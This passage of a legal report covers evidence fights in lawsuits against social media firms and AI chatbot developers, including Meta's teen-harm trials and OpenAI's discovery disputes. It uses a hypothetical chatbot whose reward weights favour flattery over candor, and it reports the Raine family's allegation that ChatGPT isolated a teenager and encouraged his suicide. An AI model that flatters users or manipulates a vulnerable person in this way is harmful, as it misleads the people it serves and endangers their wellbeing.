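Social media companies have also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields online services from many claims over what their users post. Companies could delay discovery if they could appeal as soon as a judge rejected that defense, but the Ninth and Tenth Circuits have refused to allow such appeals, according to EPIC, a privacy nonprofit. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal in the case brought by state attorneys general and declined to stop the trial, according to the California Attorney General's office (*Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order*, 2026).

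Once discovery opens, each side can ask for unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. Judges assess proportionality by weighing factors such as the cost of producing the material, the amount at stake, and which side has better access to the information. The student would do best to ask for the reward weights of the chatbot versions she used and the memos approving them, since she would struggle to justify a request for every training log the firm has.

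News publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) later objected to handing over the whole sample without first narrowing it to relevant conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision because the sample was limited, OpenAI had removed identifying details and a protective order already restricted access, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Producing a table of reward weights would not raise the same privacy problem.

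The firm is more likely to object that its weights are a trade secret. Civil judges can order a party to disclose trade secrets anyway, usually with limits on who sees them. But nobody outside the company can check whether the information deserves protection without first seeing it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of supposedly proprietary breathalyzer software whose code turned out to be mostly general algorithms.

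In January 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give authors a complete dataset used to train GPT-4, not just the documents of at least 20,000 words it had offered. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that the judge let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical specifications sealed and required a security plan. In the publishers' case, lawyers could inspect ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room without an internet connection. Copyright plaintiffs can argue for access more easily than the student can, because the wrong they allege is the copying of their work into the training data. She would have to explain how the weights bear on her injury.

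A protective order sets out who can read the records and what they may do with them. Some orders limit the most sensitive files to outside lawyers and approved experts, so the student might never read the memo about her own chatbot. Documents that the parties only exchange in discovery are not presumed to be public. When lawyers file them in support of an important motion or show them to a jury, the company needs stronger reasons to keep them sealed. If the case settles before then, nearly everything can stay private.

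### The demand for facts the claimant can't see

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, reviewed disputes over access to AI and older automated systems. Companies often argued that the other side did not need the evidence because a general description of the method was enough, the developer's own experts and studies had already answered the question, or a human had made the decision in dispute. They also argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, invade users' privacy or cost too much. The parties also fought over the form of access, who should pay for it and whether the company had kept the evidence.

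Together these arguments put claimants in what Cen and colleagues call a "Catch-22". A claimant must justify her request with facts about the system, but those facts are in the records she is requesting. They call the result the "privatization of proof", because a private company controls the evidence and can demand that justification.

Cen and colleagues' clearest example is TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. They found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over its source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In a 2015 California case, *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, the judges reasoned that published articles and patents already explained the method. Much of the evidence that the program was reliable came from its developer, Dr. Perlin, who had a financial interest in it and testified for the prosecution.

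New Jersey judges granted access in *State v. Pickett* (2021), noting that Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies. The defense could also point to FST, another DNA program. Its code left out some weakly informative parts of the DNA, which later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Reading about FST's method would not have revealed this. Experts found it only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered disclosure of the code.

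The figure of 21 out of 24 probably overstates the odds against the student, because DNA software appears mostly in criminal cases, where defendants have narrower discovery rights than civil litigants. But the firm could publish a page explaining that it trains on preferences, thumbs-up clicks and safety scores, and then make the argument that succeeded in *Chubbs*. The student's lawyers could answer with the invented example of the two replies, in which the same three signals favored candor under one set of weights and flattery under another.

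Cen and colleagues identify seven kinds of access that companies have and claimants usually lack, and argue that one kind can often replace another. The table applies their list to the student's case and gives examples of substitutes.

| Kind of access | What the firm has | What she might use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The chatbot version she used and its reward model | Supervised testing of that version |
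| Data | The ratings and clicks used in training | A random sample without names |
| Documentation | Launch memos and test reports | Testimony from the people who wrote them |
| Logs | Every user's conversations | Her own chats and a sample of other people's |
| Expertise | The engineers who built the system | An independent expert |
| Compute | Servers that can repeat the training | A test that her expert designs and the firm runs |
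| Infrastructure | Internal search and testing tools | Use of those tools during an inspection |

Substitutes for handing over the records can shift much of the work to the claimant. OpenAI let the publishers search its training data on two virtual machines, an arrangement the parties called the "sandbox". After the publishers' team had spent more than 150 hours searching, part of its work was lost. The publishers blamed OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* attributes the loss to a change the Times had requested and says that no actual data disappeared. OpenAI later agreed to help with the search, using web addresses and matching six-word sequences.

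### A three-part test, applied to reward weights and launch memos

Cen and colleagues propose a test for judges, built from existing rules on relevance, necessity and proportionality. A judge would first compare what each side can see, and would end the inquiry if the claimant could prove her case with what she already has. If the student claims only a design defect, her request for launch memos might fail, since her chats and supervised testing could show how the product behaved. If she asks for punitive damages, she has to prove what senior people knew, which testing can't show.

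The inquiry also ends if she couldn't prove her claim even with the firm's access. A judge can hardly know this without reading the memos, so part of the Catch-22 returns. Sampling is one way out. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an employment case, the judge had a sample of backup tapes restored before deciding about the rest. A judge could likewise read a few launch memos privately before ruling on the request.

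The next step compares two ratios. The request passes if

(benefit of the requested access ÷ its risk) ≥ (benefit of the baseline access ÷ its risk)

where the baseline is the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim. Cen and colleagues measure the benefit by what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access herself. The risk reflects both the size of the company's possible loss and how likely it is.

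Suppose, with invented numbers, that supervised testing is the baseline. Imitating it would cost the student $600,000, and allowing it would expose the firm to an expected loss of $60,000, a ratio of 10. Estimating the reward weights by training copies of the chatbot would cost her $2 million. If the weights are worth $5 million to the firm and have a 2% chance of leaking under a strict protective order, the firm's expected loss is $100,000. The ratio is 20, which is higher than the baseline, so she gets the weights. Without the order, a 20% chance of a leak would raise the expected loss to $1 million and cut the ratio to 2, and her request would fail. She should propose the protective order in her original request because the test leaves safeguards until the last step.

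This arithmetic works poorly for launch memos, because she can't re-create what a manager wrote, however much she spends. Her better argument is that the memos belong in the baseline when a claim requires proof of knowledge. If they do, the two ratios are equal, which is enough to pass.

In the final step, the firm can propose alternatives if they are functionally equivalent for what the student needs to prove and have at least as good a ratio. It could disclose only the proportions between the weights, which determine which reply wins. Its lawyers' summary of the launch memos would not be equivalent, because she needs to know what managers read and wrote at the time. The firm could also keep the memos secret and let the jury draw an unfavorable conclusion from their absence.

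The test is useful because it makes access to records depend on what the claimant has to prove. A plaintiff who drops her claim for punitive damages to simplify the trial may therefore lose her best argument for seeing the memos. Judges are free to ignore the test, and it would not make invented dollar figures more reliable.

### When a lawyer asks for the test

Attorney-client privilege covers legal advice but not the underlying facts, so a failure rate does not become privileged when an engineer emails it to a lawyer. A related rule, work-product protection, covers material that a party prepares because of litigation.

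Judges applied the second rule in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020). After a hacker stole customer data, the bank's outside lawyers had the security firm Mandiant report on the breach. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for much the same work. The bank first paid for the report from money it had set aside as a business expense, and shared it with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The judges found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report without any lawsuit, and ordered it to hand the report over. Target had more success in 2015, after running two investigations of its own data breach, an ordinary one and one to help its lawyers. The judge let Target withhold most of the records of the second investigation.

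The student can therefore get the red-team report that the chatbot firm writes before every launch, even if a lawyer commissioned it. If she threatens to sue and the firm's lawyers ask a tester to reproduce the failure to help plan a defense, the tester's report is probably protected, but her expert can still run the same test.

Judges have rejected other broad claims of confidentiality by AI companies. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce messages about training and the deletion of pirated books, finding that most of the requested messages were not legal advice. An OpenAI lawyer had said the company deleted two book datasets in 2022 because of "non-use". LegalReader reported that Wang later ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its motive for the deletion and let the authors'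 side question its lawyers. OpenAI appealed her ruling that it had waived privilege over the deletion, and Stein scheduled argument for January 2026.

Even a failed privilege claim can delay plaintiffs for months. In the federal litigation over social media addiction, Meta removed 73,841 documents from its privilege logs after fact discovery had closed. The plaintiffs said they would seek sanctions (Atkins, 2026, *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log*).

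### Meta's lawyers and its teen research

The crime-fraud exception, which opened tobacco companies' legal files in 1998, has divided judges in the Meta cases. The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 under the District's consumer-protection law. Meta later took back four documents it had produced in discovery, saying they contained legal advice. The documents were communications among researchers, dated between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced related federal lawsuits.

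In October 2025, after reading four documents privately, Judge Yvonne Williams ruled in *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* that Meta could not withhold them. In two, researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use it. Another concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health, and the fourth concerned a presentation for executives about harmful content that teenagers saw.

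Williams rejected the District's argument that Meta had waived privilege through its public statements and its researchers' testimony. But she found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its potential liability, and held that the exception covers such misconduct as well as crimes and fraud. She did not decide whether Meta had committed a crime, fraud or misconduct. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

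She refused to reconsider in January 2026. Within days, two California courts reached the opposite conclusion about the same documents. The federal judge found that nobody had destroyed evidence, because Meta still had the earlier versions of the study and slides (Berman 2026, *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*). He ordered Meta to hand over those versions and allowed the plaintiffs to try again if the versions turned out not to exist. The state judge held that lawyers may advise on the direction of research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, so long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

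The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice backed Meta in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). They pointed out that lawyers routinely warn employees against careless phrases such as "this is negligence", and argued that Williams's reasoning could expose any advice on reducing legal risk. In July, the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to intervene, which it would have done only if the record had "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). Her order stands, but the decision does not establish that she was right.

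The business groups have a point about wording, but advice to avoid a careless phrase is different from advice to remove a finding. The California approach gives a plaintiff most of what she needs to tell the two apart. The student's lawyers could compare the versions and show jurors that a sentence about lost sleep was removed from a report before the report reached the vice president. They couldn't show jurors the lawyer's message, and the firm could offer an innocent reason for the edit. If the firm had kept only the final version, the student's lawyers might never learn that the sentence existed.

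### Records that no longer exist

Chatbot records are easily lost. A firm may overwrite a model with each update, keep experiment data for only 90 days and let users delete their chats. The firm must stop routine deletion of relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so the student's lawyers should write to it early and list what they want kept, including the model version, its reward settings and the test results. A firm may keep a model after retiring it, but the model is of little use if nobody can run it.

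Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act on the loss of electronic records only if the party that lost them should have kept them, failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and can't restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to cure the harm. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavorable only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. A firm that carelessly overwrote the version of the chatbot the student used would therefore avoid the presumption.

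The publishers invoked this rule against OpenAI in a July 2026 motion. The News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations or made them unsearchable by compressing them, and had kept deleting some after a court ordered it to preserve them. They also alleged that it had misled the court about whether it could search its data. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had no efficient tools for searching its training data, and in 2025 that it would have to build a system to search conversations for specific content. According to the publishers, its witness admitted in April 2026 that OpenAI had already run such searches. Wang had ordered him to testify again after finding him poorly prepared the first time. Much of his testimony is redacted in the public version of the motion.

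The publishers want Wang and Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, to find that the full logs would have shown substantial copying, and to tell the jury so. They argue partly that OpenAI violated court orders, a separate ground for sanctions that doesn't require proof that OpenAI intended to deprive them of evidence. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Accused of Lying to Court in Newspaper Lawsuit* (2026). It told the court that the publishers were seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). OpenAI's account of the lawsuit, which has entries up to October 30, lists no ruling on the motion.

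OpenAI argued in 2025 that the few conversations it had destroyed could hardly matter when it was keeping tens of billions, as the court recorded in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). That would be persuasive if the missing conversations were a random selection, but in the student's case they might not be. People embarrassed by talking to a chatbot until four in the morning may be the most likely to delete their chats, in which case a sample of the remaining chats would understate the problem. The student also has to keep her own chats, since plaintiffs have the same duty to preserve evidence.

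### When the developer fails

A developer's bankruptcy can put records at risk even if nobody wants to hide them. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot reported that 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The buyer would get user data, but not the accounts or data of people under 18.

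If children's conversations are withheld from the buyer to protect their privacy, someone else has to preserve them, because they may be evidence of what the chatbot told the children. The buyer may have no use for old reward settings or launch memos, and the engineers who could explain them may have left. Bankruptcy also automatically pauses most lawsuits against the failed company, which delays discovery while staff and servers disappear.

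Bankruptcy can also help plaintiffs. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a trustee who takes over a bankrupt corporation can waive its attorney-client privilege for communications made before the bankruptcy. A trustee with no loyalty to the old managers might release legal advice that they would have fought to protect. If the managers stay in charge during the bankruptcy, they normally keep the power to waive.

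If the company behind the student's chatbot went bankrupt, her lawyers would need to act before the judge approved a sale. They could ask for an order naming who must keep the model versions, reward settings, test results, launch memos and injured users' chats, and who will pay to store them. After the sale, they could still subpoena the buyer for any records it had acquired.

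## Social media trials: what courts and juries made of the documents

In 2026 jurors decided the first US cases about whether social media companies had harmed young users, and the companies' internal documents were among the main evidence. Thousands of individuals, school districts and governments have sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat. Judges manage these similar claims by holding test cases called bellwether trials. The outcomes don't bind the other plaintiffs, but they help both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth.

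### K.G.M.'s claims and the companies' answers

K.G.M., a 20-year-old from Chico, California, won the Los Angeles verdict in March. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), she testified that she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram a few years later, before reaching its minimum age of 13. She said she would run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had received. She developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

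Her remaining claims were negligence and negligent failure to warn, so jurors did not have to decide whether an app is a "product" or whether anyone wanted to addict her. But she also sought punitive damages, which required evidence of what the companies knew. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, argued the strongest version of the case, that the companies had deliberately built addictive apps, which he called "the engineering of addiction".

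One Meta document shown to the jury read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps. Both documents are good evidence that Meta wanted young users and knew that some were below its own age limit. They are weaker evidence that it wanted children to lose control, because a company would be just as pleased if 11-year-olds came back out of enjoyment.

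Mark Zuckerberg testified that young users' safety had always been a priority. If people were having a bad experience, he asked, "why would they keep using the product?" That is a reasonable point about most products, but it applies to an app only if people who dislike it can easily leave, which K.G.M. disputed.

The companies concentrated on causation. Meta pointed to records of abuse at home and said that none of the plaintiff's therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube argued that it is closer to television than to social media. Huamani and Ortutay reported for the Associated Press, in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, that she had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, YouTube's endless feed of brief videos, according to the company's data.

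Internal documents could not rebut this defense, because a figure about 11-year-olds in general can't show what made one girl ill. K.G.M. relied on her own testimony about features such as infinite scroll, and on an expert who testified that such features can cause this kind of harm. She also had to prove that a warning would have helped. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court sent the case to trial in her *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), where she noted that K.G.M.'s mother had learned of the dangers from a television program. The mother testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known earlier.

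### What the jurors found

The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. Ten of the twelve sided with K.G.M., one more than she needed. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) list seven questions about each company, and the *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* contains an eighth, about punitive damages. The jurors answered yes to all eight for both companies.

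| What the jurors had to decide | State of mind that a "yes" establishes |
|---|---|
| Was the company negligent in designing or operating the platform? | None |
| Did it know, or should it reasonably have known, that the platform was dangerous or likely to be dangerous to minors? | Knowledge or negligence, without saying which |
| Did it know, or should it reasonably have known, that users would not realize the danger? | Knowledge or negligence, without saying which |
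| Did it fail to give an adequate warning that a reasonable company would have given? | None |
| Was its negligence, or its failure to warn, a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.? | None |
| Did it act with malice, oppression or fraud, by clear and convincing evidence? | At least conscious disregard, or intentional deceit |

The verdict forms had no question about whether the companies had set out to addict children. Huamani and Ortutay wrote that the jury determined the companies "knew" of the danger, omitting the alternative "or should it reasonably have known". MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* described a finding that the companies had harmed K.G.M. "by designing their services to be addictive". Lanier argued this, and some jurors may have believed him, but they could have given every answer on the forms without accepting his argument.

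Only the last answer shows more than carelessness. Conscious disregard can amount to malice, so the jurors could give that answer without finding that anyone wanted to cause harm. They did not have to say whether they had found malice, oppression or fraud, or which executives' state of mind they had relied on.

The jurors assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, which set each company's share of the $3 million in compensation. After hearing more evidence, they awarded $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, the Daily Journal reported. In total, Meta owes $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million unless they win on appeal.

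### The post-trial ruling and Meta's appeal

The companies asked Kuhl to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused on June 9. She had to decide only whether jurors had enough evidence for their conclusions. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from K.G.M.'s side, she upheld the punitive damages against Meta because the evidence showed "willful and conscious disregard" for minors' rights and safety, a finding of recklessness.

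She used stronger language about YouTube. MediaPost quoted her as writing that the company used "design features that would maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction". But the phrase describes what the features would do, and she was summarizing evidence that the jurors were entitled to believe.

Meta filed its notice of appeal on July 7 and was to set out its arguments in later filings, according to ABC News. Such appeals often take more than a year. According to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), Meta expects to win because it considers K.G.M.'s case an improper way around Section 230 and the First Amendment. If the appeals judges agree, the strength of the documents will matter as little as it did in Oklahoma's opioid case.

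### The line between design and content

Because Section 230 limits claims over users' posts and the First Amendment protects a platform's editorial choices, plaintiffs sue over design. They argue that features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications harm children whatever the posts are about.

Meta's best reply was that infinite scroll had merely led K.G.M. to watch content, so any harm came from the content. Kuhl rejected this because courts have refused to extend Section 230 to every claim that would not exist without users' posts. A feature that drives someone to keep watching harmful videos can itself be a cause of the harm. Since K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll hurt her, Kuhl let the jury decide whether design or content was responsible.

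Kuhl answered the First Amendment question similarly. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show and how to rank them as protected expression, much like a newspaper editor's. Kuhl thought endless scroll was different because it affects how people use a platform regardless of what they see.

The line between design and content determines which engagement records a jury hears about and how it may use them. Suppose a video app runs two A/B tests on teenagers. The first finds that autoplay makes them sleep less, and the second finds that showing girls more dieting videos keeps them on the app longer. Under Kuhl's approach, the first test is evidence about design. The company would object that the second concerns content, and a judge might well agree, although a decision to launch the dieting feed could reveal a worse state of mind.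 Kuhl repeatedly told the K.G.M. jurors not to consider content, and ABC News reported that the defendants often objected when questions came close to it.

A training objective is harder to classify as either design or publishing. A plaintiff can call it a design choice, because a feed that maximizes predicted watch time does so whether the videos are about dieting or chess. But the objective usually harms people through the videos it selects, and the company will argue that selecting videos is publishing.

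The training objective might also decide how far the First Amendment applies. In *Moody*, the justices expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave, without any standards about content. A company that ranks purely by predicted watch time therefore has a weaker claim to be acting as an editor than one that also demotes misinformation. A company's reward weights could help prove which kind of feed it runs, so a plaintiff may need them to overcome a First Amendment defense before using them to prove intent.

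In the separate federal litigation, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers read Section 230 more strictly. She allowed state attorneys general to base their unfair-design claims on only three kinds of features: appearance-altering filters, tools for limiting time, and Instagram's provision for multiple accounts. Infinite scroll, which was central in Los Angeles, was not among them.

The states also claimed that Meta had deceived the public, which made a wider range of documents admissible. If an executive says a product is not addictive, internal research on addiction is relevant to whether the statement was true, even if the plaintiff could not sue over the features the research covered.

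### New Mexico's two judgments

New Mexico's case depended less on engagement. State investigators posed as children on Meta's platforms and recorded the sexual solicitations they received and how Meta responded. The state used internal messages to argue that Meta had repeatedly ignored warnings, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). The jury took less than a day to find against Meta and set the $375 million penalty.

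That penalty required willfulness, so the New Mexico jury's finding about state of mind was more definite than the Los Angeles jury's answer on failure to warn. But the New Mexico finding concerned deceptive and unconscionable trade practices, and the state had not asked the jurors whether Meta meant to addict anyone.

A judge then heard the state's public nuisance claim without a jury and in August ordered Meta to pay $567 million toward repairing harm to young people in the state. The order also required Meta to change its platforms, including limits on time and notifications for young users. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reported that the judge likened Meta to a polluting factory. The comparison suggests that intent matters little to this remedy, since a factory can pollute a town's air without meaning to. Oklahoma's highest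 court had refused to extend nuisance law to a lawful product, so the theory may be vulnerable in other states.

In October, a judge in another New Mexico case ordered Meta to pay a far larger penalty, $25 billion, after a jury found that the company had misled Facebook users about the privacy of their data and its handling of hate speech, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The case was not about addiction. Meta said it would appeal.

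### What the states could prove about Meta's executives

The attorneys general of 29 states sued Meta together in 2023 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, alleging that it had knowingly designed features that encouraged compulsive use, misled the public about the danger, and collected data from children under 13 without parental consent. Meta asked Gonzalez Rogers to rule for it before trial. She refused in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which contains many excerpts from Meta's files.

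Meta argued that its denials of addiction could not be false because the main diagnostic manuals don't list "social media addiction". The judge answered that the company had denied addiction in general terms, without referring to any diagnosis. A reasonable person could take the denials to mean that Meta did not design its apps in ways that make teenagers use them compulsively, to their detriment.

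Meta also argued, as the tobacco companies had, that even if some employees thought the apps were addictive, their knowledge could not be attributed to the executives who denied it. Gonzalez Rogers looked for evidence of what each executive knew. Zuckerberg had received two emails in 2019 about problematic use, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, was copied on one of them. Asked under oath whether Meta knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users, Zuckerberg answered yes. Antigone Davis, the head of safety, had written about "issues we are seeing crop up, such as around addiction". The judge concluded that all three may have known.

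The emails and sworn answer are much better evidence than employees' more colorful remarks. One employee wrote that "IG is a drug" and that Mosseri "freaked out" when the employee brought up dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. A long search would probably find such a remark in any large company's files, so the message is useful mainly because it suggests Mosseri had heard the warning.

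Records of targets can contradict an executive more directly. In 2021 a senator asked Davis whether Meta's business model included getting "more eyeballs for a longer amount of time". She replied that this was "not actually how we build our products". Elsewhere in her order, Gonzalez Rogers cited company goals, which included increasing time spent by 12% and described US teenagers as "key". These goals are strong evidence against Davis's denial, though they do not show that anyone wanted addicted users. Another employee had worried that pushing for more sessions "incentivizes us to make our product more addictive", which is evidence that someone inside Meta saw this risk.

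The document that came closest to showing an intent to exploit teenagers was about using their biology to guide product strategy. Its writer noted that teenagers are sensitive to the "feel good effects of dopamine" and added, "This presents opportunities for us." The judge held that the states had enough evidence of scienter, the legal term for a culpable state of mind, to satisfy the most demanding of their laws. She spelled out Colorado's standard, "knowingly or recklessly". She also had to read the evidence in the states' favor, because she was deciding only whether the case needed a trial. Before finding that the company acted on purpose, jurors would want to know whether anyone had built a feature because of the document.

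Some of the records help Meta. In a 2023 Instagram presentation, 56% of the teenagers surveyed said they had difficulty managing their time on social media. Those who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. This is evidence that Meta knew about the problem, but it also supports Zuckerberg's argument that a company loses users by making them miserable. A company that knew this might want to reduce the harm, or it might only want to keep people from leaving.

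The states had a stronger argument about the tools Meta offered for limiting use. Internal documents suggested that some of these tools "served as proof points" but did little to change behavior, which is similar to the allegation about TikTok's screen-time limit. If Meta promoted tools it knew hardly worked, the documents are better evidence of deception than of intent to addict users.

### A trial that ended after eight days

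The trial opened in Oakland on August 18 with the claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. In the first week, jurors heard from Mosseri and from current and former employees who had designed the platforms or studied teenagers' use of safety tools. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader, also testified. The states' lawyers had expected to call Zuckerberg, but the parties settled on August 26, before he took the stand.

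Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion, of which about $12.2 billion is guaranteed over ten years. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explained in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and payments. Texas settled separately for about $1 billion. Gonzalez Rogers approved the main agreement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

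According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the settlement will limit teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restrictions. Teenagers can also choose a feed that is not personalized, and an independent auditor will check compliance. Meta can keep infinite scroll, as Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix.

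The size of the payment is weak evidence of what the jurors would have made of the documents. Meta calculated that losing could have cost it as much as $1.4 trillion, because the penalties multiply with the number of young users. Even at a 2% chance of that result, its expected loss would have been $28 billion, so it could have had good reason to settle while thinking it would probably win.

### What the settlements leave undecided

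Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The parties intend that nobody can use the settlement agreement as evidence in other cases, and federal rules already bar offering a settlement to prove that a disputed claim was valid. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, the agreement does not release claims by individuals or school districts, and it sets no legal standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions. Another child who sues Meta must still prove that its design was unreasonable and harmed her.

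The settlement also left undecided what limits a court could have imposed on Meta. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reported concern that some of the terms would not survive constitutional scrutiny if a law or court had imposed them. Haley Hinkle, of the advocacy group Fairplay, told Bansal and Hendrix that by asking a court to approve the terms, Meta had admitted that law enforcers can regulate platform design. Her claim goes too far, because a company can agree to limits that a government could not force on it.

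Other plaintiffs will want to argue that if Meta can impose a two-hour limit now, it could have done so years ago. In negligence cases, the rule against using later fixes to prove fault will usually stop them.

Plaintiffs can also read many of the documents. In June Gonzalez Rogers refused to seal the materials cited in her order, finding it insufficient that Meta considered them confidential or proprietary. A plaintiff can now quote the 12% target in a complaint before obtaining anything in discovery, though she will still need an admissible copy and a reason it is relevant to her own case.

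The private test cases have produced few answers since March. After K.G.M., the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with all the companies, Claims Journal reported. Jury selection in the second Los Angeles trial began on October 28. Meta had settled with one of the two plaintiffs days earlier and settled with the other on October 30. Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on November 2, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

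K.G.M.'s is the only one of these private test cases to have reached a verdict, and its jurors accepted that the companies had been more than careless. Meta's records have persuaded jurors and judges that the company consciously disregarded a danger, or could have. No jury has had to decide whether Meta wanted children to be unable to stop using its products. Plaintiffs who can win compensation and punitive damages without proving that intent have little reason to put the question on the verdict form.

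## Lawsuits over AI chatbots

Families suing AI chatbot companies allege worse intentions than the social media plaintiffs had to prove, with less evidence. When they wrote their complaints, they had the victims' chats, the companies' published documents and former employees' statements to reporters, and had to infer the rest. No chatbot injury case appears to have reached a jury, so those inferences remain untested at trial.

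### The Raine family's complaint

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents found the conversations on his devices and sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family, and encouraged and helped him to end his life. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on it, according to the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's law firm, Edelson PC, filed that October.

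To show intent, the family alleges that OpenAI loosened its published rules on self-harm to keep people talking, cut safety testing short, and released GPT-4o despite knowing the danger. The lawyers make some of these allegations "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe them but can't yet prove them. They include the claim that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after it changed the rules. Courts allow such pleading when the defendant has the relevant information, but the plaintiffs are in effect guessing what a document contains.

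OpenAI's changes to its rules on self-harm are on the public record. In July 2022, its guidelines for training ChatGPT called for a refusal such as "I can't answer that" when someone requested self-harm content. On May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI published its first Model Spec. Under it, when users raised mental health topics, the assistant was to let them feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and it "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

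The lawyers overstate both changes. They write that the 2022 rule made ChatGPT refuse any discussion of suicide, but the rule they reproduce covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A frightened teenager asking for help is not obviously requesting such content. Their summary of the amended complaint, *News Alert* (2025), describes the February change as downgrading the ban on encouraging self-harm. But Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* that OpenAI kept that ban elsewhere in the document, and the lawyers acknowledge this in the complaint.

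### The alleged preference for engagement

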